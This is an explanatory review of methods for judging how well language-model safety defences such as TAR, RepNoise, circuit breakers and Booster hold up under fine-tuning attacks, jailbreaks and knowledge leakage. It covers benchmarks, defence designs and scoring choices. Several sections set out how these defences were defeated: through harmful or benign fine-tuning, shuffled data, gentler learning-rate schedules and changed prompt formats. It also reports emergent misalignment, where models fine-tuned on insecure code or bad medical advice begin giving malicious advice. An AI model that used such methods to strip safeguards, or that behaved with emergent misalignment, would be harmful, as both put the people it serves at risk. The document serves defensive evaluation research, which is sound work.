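# Choosing a primary robustness measure for language-model defences: alignment loss after fine-tuning, jailbreak susceptibility and leakage

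## What a robustness measure for a defence has to show

A language-model defence, also called a safeguard, is a change to a model or its training that is meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Its robustness is how well it works when someone tries to defeat it. The same defence can score well on one common measure of robustness and badly on another.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested representation rerouting, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. They used it to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Their best prompt attack raised accuracy to only 28%, so testing with prompts alone would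 have made the defence look nearly perfect. Their best attack on the model's weights or activations brought accuracy back to 66%, and none of their fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 16 training steps.

### Refusal, fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This objective does not make the model helpful or safe, so developers train it again on smaller, more carefully chosen data to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. This data consists of example answers and preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for the kind of answers people rated higher, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In safety training, the better answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

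In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the product of this training a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. The mechanism is added to whatever the model learned in pretraining. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that attackers who retrain a model are often just removing the refusals, because the harmful knowledge is already there.

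Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small dataset. Each example pairs an input *u* (with a system prompt *s*, the standing instructions that precede the user's message) with a target answer *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ, the numbers the model computes with, that makes the target answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

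The formula is the same whether the target answers are polite customer-service replies or bomb recipes.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W₀ now multiplies it by W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension *r*, the rank, is tiny. A matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the size used in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have about 98,000. Hu and colleagues used this method to shrink the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By reducing the resources needed for fine-tuning, LoRA made it easier both to customise models and to attack them.

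Much of this work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. That model is long obsolete, but the lesson still holds that a model that behaves well at release may not behave well after further training.

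A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. Some jailbreaks are role-play stories that people write by hand, and some translate the request into a language that safety training barely covered. Others come from software that searches for a string of odd tokens to append to the request, or from a second model that keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

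### What the attacker can touch

An attacker who can only prompt the model can choose its input and read its output. The provider can filter both and can replace the model at any time.

A provider's fine-tuning service also gives customers indirect access to training. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can then use the changed model but never sees its weights. In the service that Qi and colleagues attacked, the number of passes over the data was the only training parameter customers could set. The provider can inspect the data, adjust the training, or repair the model afterwards.

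A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download, run and change. The provider cannot control or recall the downloaded copies. An attacker can train the model for as long as their hardware and money last, edit its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), or run it without a filter. An attacker with leaked or stolen weights can do the same.

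Each of these levels includes the attacks possible at the levels below it. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also prompt the model, and whoever holds the weights can do both, so a defence for open weights has to survive prompts as well as training. The levels nest in this way only for the model itself, not for the product around it, because a prompt that a provider's filter would catch may work on a downloaded copy.

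*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights, but its threat model covers only fine-tuning, not jailbreaks. That is a fair scope for a paper about one method. Kuo and colleagues object that real attackers would not keep to it, since someone who holds the weights will probably try cheaper methods that need no training before paying for a fine-tuning run.

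### Three families of measure

Alignment drop is the increase in a model's harmful or misaligned behaviour after a stated fine-tuning run. It shows how much of the safe behaviour survives further training, whether by an attacker using harmful examples or a company adapting the model to its own documents. The result depends heavily on the attack budget, meaning the steps, data, attempts or time that the test allows. Tamirisa and colleagues cap the budget well below what pretraining requires, because anyone with those resources could train an unguarded model from scratch. Tests of this kind also need a utility constraint, a rule that an attack or defence counts only if the model's general abilities largely survive. Overwriting the weights with noise would make a model very hard to misuse, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, but also useless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)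 applies the rule to attacks and discards any that lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%. Its attacks include fine-tuning and direct interference with activations, both forms of tampering.

Jailbreak susceptibility is how often prompts get past the safeguards of a model exactly as its developer released it. It is usually reported as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which answers are harmful. A test finds only the failures its attacks reach, so the ASR gives a lower bound on the worst case but no upper bound. An adaptive attack, which the tester adjusts to the particular defence, raises the lower bound, but no tester will search every possible prompt. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more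 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

Leakage is suppressed behaviour or knowledge that still comes out where the defence should have stopped it. Measuring it tests how complete the suppression was. Knowledge typically leaks when a model still answers questions on a subject its developer tried to remove, perhaps only when they come in an unusual format. Behaviour leaks when something unwanted shows up outside the setting where the developer thought it was contained. No attacker is needed, since an ordinary user can trigger leakage by accident. The term also overlaps with the other two families (a jailbreak brings out suppressed knowledge as well), so a leakage figure means little unless the report states what leaked and under what conditions.

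Much of the work on leaking behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model that has learned to write code with hidden security holes may start giving malicious advice about everyday life. In conditional misalignment, the misbehaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data or the prompt used with that data, so an evaluation with ordinary questions can miss it.

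### The benchmarks

Four collections supply most of the harmful requests. AdvBench, the oldest and crudest of those used in jailbreak studies, contains 520 prompts written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them, so a defence that handles this topic well gets credit for it 24 times.

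The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 prompts in six categories, from illegal goods to disinformation. It includes a prompt only if the major providers' models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. An automated judge scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer that neither refuses nor helps scores close to 0.

HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, is broader. Its 510 harmful behaviours include 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 with a passage of context and 110 with an image, and a trained classifier judges most of the answers. BeaverTails is a large set of question-and-answer pairs that people have labelled for safety across 14 kinds of harm. Researchers use it for test questions and for training both attacks and defences, so it is worth checking that no item is used for both testing and training in one experiment.

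WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, measures knowledge rather than compliance. The full benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because its questions test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer yields 46%, so a model could score in the thirties or forties without knowing any biology.

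The standard tests of general ability are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, and a language model grades the answers out of ten. Multiple-choice and conversation tests can reveal different kinds of damage. One defended model in the study by Che and colleagues could still answer multiple-choice questions but could barely hold a conversation. Its MMLU score fell from 0.64 to 0.52, while its MT-Bench score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

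Emergent misalignment has its own test of eight open-ended questions, none of which mentions the subject of the fine-tuning. They include what the model would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, how to make money quickly, and what to do about a tiresome husband. Testers sample many answers to each question and have a judge model mark the misaligned ones. With so few questions, a model can behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere.

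### The defences

Some defences work only if a provider controls the fine-tuning. Others are built into the model before release, and Hossain and colleagues point out that only these can protect open weights. Most of the defences below are of this second kind.

Refusal training is the baseline. It teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. This changes only the model's output and leaves its ability to produce harmful answers unchanged.

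Circuit breaking changes a model's internal representations of harmful text. In the version called representation rerouting, Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024) train the model on both harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, training pushes the representations until they are orthogonal to the original model's, meaning that they have no direction in common. On harmless text, it keeps them close to the original. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, it then produces gibberish or a refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that this should work against unseen attacks, because the representation of a harmful answer does not depend on the trick that elicited it. This argument assumes that the weights do not change.

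Latent adversarial training also works on the model's hidden activations. During training, an artificial adversary perturbs them in whatever direction makes bad behaviour most likely, and the model learns to behave well anyway. Researchers often combine this method with circuit breaking or unlearning.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model to resist fine-tuning attacks. The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. At each step, TAR simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the current weights, measures how harmful the attacked copies have become, and updates the original weights to reduce that harm. A second term keeps the model's processing of harmless text close to what it was. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's training loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker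 soon recovered. Pushing the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty in its predictions instead kept working for the whole simulated run.

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general competence, rather than trying to block the fine-tuning. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, the method trains the model until its gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions, so that weight updates that improve it at a harmful task make it worse at harmless ones. The attacker ends up with a model too degraded to be useful.

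Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set (say, papers on dangerous pathogens) and a retain set of ordinary text. Some methods raise the model's prediction error on the forget set. RMU instead pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text towards a random direction. Representation rerouting can also be used for unlearning, as in the experiment by Che and colleagues.

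Pretraining data filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of suspect terms, and in one version a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. However, a developer cannot apply it to a model that already exists.

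Developers can use inoculation prompting when they have to fine-tune on data that may teach a bad trait. They add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the trait, such as a request for insecure code before examples of it, and leave the instruction out at deployment. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training should do less to change how the model behaves without it. A natural way to test for leakage is to use prompts that resemble the missing instruction.

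## Attacking a defence by fine-tuning

A fine-tuning test compares a model that has the defence with the same model without it. The tester measures how harmful and how capable both are, trains both further in the same way, and measures again. The tester has to choose the training data, the budget, how many settings and random seeds to try, and the utility constraint. Researchers have reversed the verdict on a defence by changing just one of these choices.

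For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues fixed most of these choices in advance and applied them to 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence built in. Each model faced nine attacks:

- Two train the model on harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident.
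- Two train it on openly harmful answers, and a third does the same in French.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to comply when a harmful request arrives in a particular framing.
- One leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt while the model runs.

Hossain and colleagues used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each attack that involves training. They then reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 0.45 could fall to about 0.41.

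Each of the 21 models had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, though plain training on harmful answers was nearly as damaging. Greater size does not seem to make a model more resistant. In a smaller set of trials, the same attack brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the eight-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

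### Which data to train on

Fine-tuning on harmless data simulates ordinary customers, and fine-tuning on harmful data simulates attackers. A defence can do well on one and badly on the other, as contrastive representation learning (CRL) did in TamperBench. CRL extends circuit breaking by training the model to cluster its internal representations of harmful prompts, so that it cannot produce a detailed answer to any one of them.

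After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a harmfulness score of 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious fine-tuning, both versions averaged 0.85. The second result is not very surprising, because CRL was designed to withstand adversarial prompts and perturbed activations, not changes to the weights. CRL might still be useful to a company that only wants its customers' fine-tuning to do less accidental damage.

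Even CRL's gain of 0.09 under benign fine-tuning is uncertain, because it comes from a single defended model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, general instruction-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. After four passes through Dolly, a one-billion-parameter Llama fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. That difference is as large as CRL's gain, though the comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ and TamperBench reports the worst of many runs.

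The choice of harmless data also affects the result. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from unfamiliar content and not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that the choice of examples within a harmless dataset can determine whether the test detects serious harm. A benign test should therefore use data like the customers' own, or several different datasets, and the report should name the datasets used.

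Fine-tuning a model through its provider's service is a fair test of what a customer would end up with, but it cannot isolate how well the model itself resists fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, its harmfulness fell. They suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures during training or when the model answered.

Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples tests for emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception and power-seeking, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code, because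 any fine-tuning can weaken alignment slightly.

Two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both seeds tried, and three more met it with only one. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned. Their explanation is that bad medical advice is close in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety, while insecure code is far from them. Anyone testing whether a defence stops bad behaviour from spreading should therefore use test questions on subjects far from the training data, because otherwise the test partly measures whether the model learned what it was taught.

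### How long to train

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of attack strength by running a deliberately weak attack beside a strong one. The weak attack allowed at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. They included it because the developers of several defences had planned for weaker attackers than the one in the main test. They first searched for the weak attack's best settings on the undefended model, then tuned each defence against that attack, and finally searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on each tuned defence.

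Booster, one of the defences, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises the model for any resulting improvement at harmful answers. Against the weak attack, the tuned Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same method lowered a Llama base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the strong attack, every tested configuration of Booster and of a TAR variant ended at 0.82 or higher on all three models.

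Whether Booster works depends on who is attacking. A customer might mix a small share of harmful examples into a mostly innocent dataset to get past a provider's checks. Someone who holds the weights faces no such checks and has no reason to dilute the harmful data. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to certifying household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks.

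Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. Part of the problem is that the attacker chooses how much fine-tuning to do after the defender has settled on a defence.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to each of four open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and attacked each defended model with the same harmful dataset at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each run consisted of three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, they measured harmfulness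 on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails requests and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

The repeated measurements follow an older rule from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. The rule is to plot the attacker's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not improve it. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the test stopped too early.

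In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The mean rise in harmfulness score was 0.372, and in most runs harmfulness had begun to climb within the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. (These scores are not comparable with TamperBench's, which come from different prompts and a different version of the StrongREJECT judge.)

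The smallest of the 72 rises was 0.022, and each run used a single seed, so a few of the rises may amount to very little. One defence, VAA, also held up on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains hardest on the safety examples that the model is most likely to forget, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout fine-tuning at every learning rate. But Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability at release with VAA, against 0.664 without it. Fine-tuning lasted three passes, and Zloczower and colleagues do not know whether VAA would withstand more.

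They attribute the general pattern to how developers build these defences. They reviewed 15 defences and found four templates for the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. All four include an ordinary safety loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well, but each represents the future attacker differently. In the table, θ stands for the model's weights, $L_c$ for its error on ordinary tasks, and $L_h$ for its error at predicting harmful answers. The coefficients λ, β and α set how much each term counts.

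| Template | Training loss | What the protection covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded change | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Changes δ to the weights or activations that fall inside a chosen set Δ | Vaccine, VAA |
| Removing harmful information | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | The representations of harmful text that exist when the defender trains | RepNoise |
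| Simulated attack | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack | Attacks that resemble the simulated one, often a single step | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | The link, near the released weights, between getting better at harmful tasks and getting worse at ordinary ones | SEAM, SDD |

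Some defences don't account for prolonged fine-tuning. The simplest example is Booster, whose loss penalises progress after one simulated harmful step but has no term for later steps. Similarly, a bounded-change defence keeps the model safe within a certain distance of the released weights, but an attacker who has the weights can train the model past that distance.

The 72 runs fit this explanation but do not prove it. None of the six tested defences removes harmful information, so the runs do not test that template. The undefended models also became harmful under the same training, so enough training on harmful answers may overcome any safety training, whatever the form of its loss. Under either explanation, a defence's result at one training budget is poor evidence of how it will perform at a larger one.

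Whether fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment can depend on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model about every five steps during a run of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 but showed no significant misalignment compared with the same model fine-tuned on secure code. By the end of the run, it scored about three points worse on the 10-point scale. Misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and seed. In five of these, training could have stopped at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the skill and showed no significant misalignment.

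If a tester stops training at step 8, a model defended against emergent misalignment will behave well, but so would any other model at that point. The test is informative about the defence only if the undefended control becomes misaligned. This mistake is much less likely with medical data, where misalignment appeared on average after about 39% of the training progress and no model reached 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned.

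Some misalignment can also remain in a model described as having "no significant misalignment". When Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to the copy of Qwen3-235B from the safe stopping point, it behaved much like the fully trained copy.

### How many settings and seeds to try

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is one of the most important fine-tuning settings besides length. OpenAI's service did not let Schreiber and Goldstein save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Testing only at the low rate would have made the problem look fairly mild.

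The best evidence on how fragile these tests can be comes from Qi and colleagues, who re-examined two defences for open-weight models, TAR and RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the released models and made small changes to the tests, staying within the kinds of attack that the developers had said they were defending against.

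The original RepNoise test used the training data in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also reran three of the original attacks on TAR with five seeds each. TAR had reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 25%, the level of guessing. The original paper reported that two of these attacks had no effect and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the defence. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but towards the end that favoured the defence.

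Both teams had written their own fine-tuning code. Qi and colleagues replaced it with a widely used standard library and kept the other settings the same. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise gave no visible protection.

In TAR-protected models, error jumped suddenly during the first few training steps, which seems to have made some of the attacks fail. When Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule so that training began more gently, the jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the suppressed knowledge every time. Much of TAR's resistance seems to have come from making the start of training unstable, which an attacker would notice and correct.

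Changing the prompt format was enough to get around the first released version of TAR, without any fine-tuning. The standard version of WMDP-Bio compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues instead put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from the full reply. Accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45%. A second version of TAR fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

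**Harmless data.** Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise had suppressed. Fine-tuning a TAR model on the biology text it was meant to retain brought back much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. If a model can recover knowledge without seeing it again, the defence probably hadn't removed it.

The shuffled data and the five seeds show that testers should repeat runs. Testers should also try adaptive attacks such as the new schedule, which no number of repeats would have found.

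Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR results were reported. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first method to prove robust under the testing they considered, and their main table gave the average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA. Those two largely broke the defence, as the original paper reported, but they count for only one fourteenth of the average. An attacker would look for the attack that works best, so the worst case should be reported first. The average still gives some indication of how much searching an attacker might need to do, which is why TamperBench reports both.

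Searching attack settings thoroughly takes a lot of compute. TamperBench's main experiment runs 40 trials of each of eight training attacks on 21 models, or 6,720 fine-tuning runs, yet it does not repeat each setting with several seeds. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed throughout their 324,000 training steps. A smaller team could reasonably search widely with single runs, then repeat the strongest few attacks with about five seeds each. Taking the maximum of many noisy runs favours the attacker, but a real attacker can also run many attacks and keep the best result.

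### The undefended control

Attacking the undefended model takes as much work as attacking the defended one, but the defended model's score is hard to interpret without it. A score of 0.52 after an attack could be a big improvement or none. In the Llama-3.1 runs, the undefended model scored 0.528, so 0.52 was almost no improvement.

The control has to be the same model, not a similar one. In TamperBench, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 after malicious tuning and the base version of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84. The two refused at about the same rate after the attacks, 12% and 10%, so the smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing, not because it was safer. Models can also start at different levels. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, which leaves little room for a rise.

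The defended and undefended models should also each get a full search for the strongest attack settings. Reusing the undefended model's strongest settings on the defended one takes less compute but favours the defence, which may only have changed which settings work. Against TAR, for example, some ordinary configurations failed while a slightly gentler schedule succeeded.

### The utility constraint

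A search for attacks that considers only compliance can badly damage the model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The model got a high harmfulness score but would have been of little use.

The constraint matters most for defences like SEAM, SDD and CTRAP, which try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. If the tester ignores ability, these defences look like failures even when they work as intended. CTRAP on Zephyr is a borderline case from Zloczower and colleagues. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of about 13%. This final model would count as a successful attack under a 20% rule but not under TamperBench's 10% rule. VAA on Qwen3 is a clearer case, because ability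 fell from 0.455 to 0.255 while harmfulness peaked at 0.363, leaving the attacker with a poor model that was not especially harmful.

There is no argument that 10% is the correct limit, so it helps to report results at more than one. Hossain and colleagues also give figures for 20% and for no limit, and harmfulness rises as the limit loosens. They measured MMLU-Pro on only 560 questions. For a model that scores 0.45, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.02 and the permitted loss under the 10% limit is 0.045, so some attacks near the limit will pass or fail by chance.

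The choice of ability test matters relatively little for broad skills. When an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a benchmark of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro scores at all, so testers concerned about dangerous biology should measure useful biology skills separately.

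The rule also misses any damage done by the defence itself, because it compares the attacked model with the defended model before the attack, not with the original. In TamperBench, CTRL (which rewrites the safety-training data) and T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 before any attack began. TAR caused a smaller drop. Malicious tuning still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 for CTRL and T-Vaccine. Limiting an attacker to a 10% loss from a score of 0.08 is a weak constraint, and the model has already lost most of its usefulness to its owner. The results should therefore include the abilities of the defended model before the attack and the undefended model, alongside the harmfulness score.

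## Turning a fine-tuning attack into a score

Measuring a model repeatedly during a fine-tuning attack gives a curve of harmfulness against training steps. To compare defences, researchers reduce each curve to a single number. There are at least five ways to do this, and the choice can change which defence ranks best.

In a hypothetical test, a tester attacks three copies of one model for 400 steps and measures harmfulness before the attack and after every 100 steps. The undefended copy scores 0.15, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70. The copy with defence A scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55, and the copy with defence B scores 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65. In the formulas, $h(t)$ is a copy's harmfulness score after $t$ steps, $u(t)$ is the undefended copy's score, $T$ is the length of the attack, and φ is a threshold the tester chooses, here 0.50.

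| Score | Formula | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment drop | $h(T) - h(0)$ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Final level | $h(T)$ | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Protection | $u(T) - h(T)$ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Time to failure (steps) | $\min\{t : h(t) \ge \varphi\}$ | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Area under the curve | $\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T h(t)\,dt$ | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

A good defence has a low alignment drop, final level and area, and a high protection and time to failure. Defence B does much better than A on alignment drop, but A does better on the other four scores. Measured by area, B is no better than no defence.

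The alignment drop is useful to a company that already accepts the released model and wants to know whether its customers' training will weaken its alignment. The drop doesn't show whether the model is safe afterwards, but the final level does. Protection shows how much of that level is due to the defence. Defences built into the same model share one undefended score, so protection and final level always rank them the same way. Protection adds information to the comparison only when the underlying models differ.

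Time to failure supports a claim about how much fine-tuning an attack needs. The area under the curve gives a better score to a defence that fails late, even if it ends at the same level as one that failed early. It is the hardest of the five to interpret, because it averages over all the checkpoints (the copies saved during training), whereas an attacker keeps the most harmful copy that still works. If the curve rises and falls, the "final" level should therefore be the highest level at any checkpoint that passes the utility constraint.

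### When a small drop reflects a bad start

Defence B has a small drop mainly because it starts at 0.45. The undefended copy levels off at 0.70, so B had about 0.25 of safety to lose and lost 0.20. Defence A had 0.65 to lose and lost 0.50. The proportional losses are nearly the same, 80% for B and 77% for A.

Something similar happens with Mistral-7B-Instruct in TamperBench, where the strongest attack raised the harmfulness score by only 0.26, from 0.64 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also attacked the base version, which has had no instruction training, and its score rose by at least 0.55, from 0.31 to 0.86 or above. The instruction-trained model was more harmful than the base model before the attack and among the most harmful after it, but it appears about twice as robust when robustness is measured by the change in score.

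The base model's low starting score was not a sign of safety either. Of the ten answers Hossain and colleagues read, four were incoherent and only one was a refusal. The attack taught the model to answer properly, which probably explains part of the measured rise in harmfulness.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) contains a more extreme case, with harmfulness measured as the share of unsafe answers. Harmful fine-tuning raised this share from 63% to 79% in a Llama-2-7B model without safety training, and from 3% to 70% in the same model with full safety training. The model without safety training had the smaller rise, yet it gave more unsafe answers both before and after the attack. The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues show the same pattern. Their best tampering attack raised the original model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 0.70 to 0.71,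 a smaller rise than for any of the unlearned models, because no knowledge had been removed from the original.

The drop is still a sensible way to measure how harmless customer training affects safety. *LoX* (2025) calls the difference in attack success rate before and after fine-tuning "safety degradation", and measures it after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the models in that comparison had received different amounts of safety training, so they may have started at different attack success rates. The rates after fine-tuning are easier to interpret, at 33% for the model with the fewest safety examples and 15% for the one with the most. Anyone who reports a drop should give the starting level beside it, and should not use drops to rank models that start at different levels.

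### Multiplying safety by ability

The five scores ignore what happens to the model's general abilities. A tester can deal with this through a utility constraint, as TamperBench does, or can build ability into the score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, chose the latter. They fine-tuned 11 open models for 500 steps with each of four attacks, mostly on biology text, and tested each model every 100 steps. Safety was the error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability was the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). They multiplied the two at each checkpoint and added up the products over the attack, which gives the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

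$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

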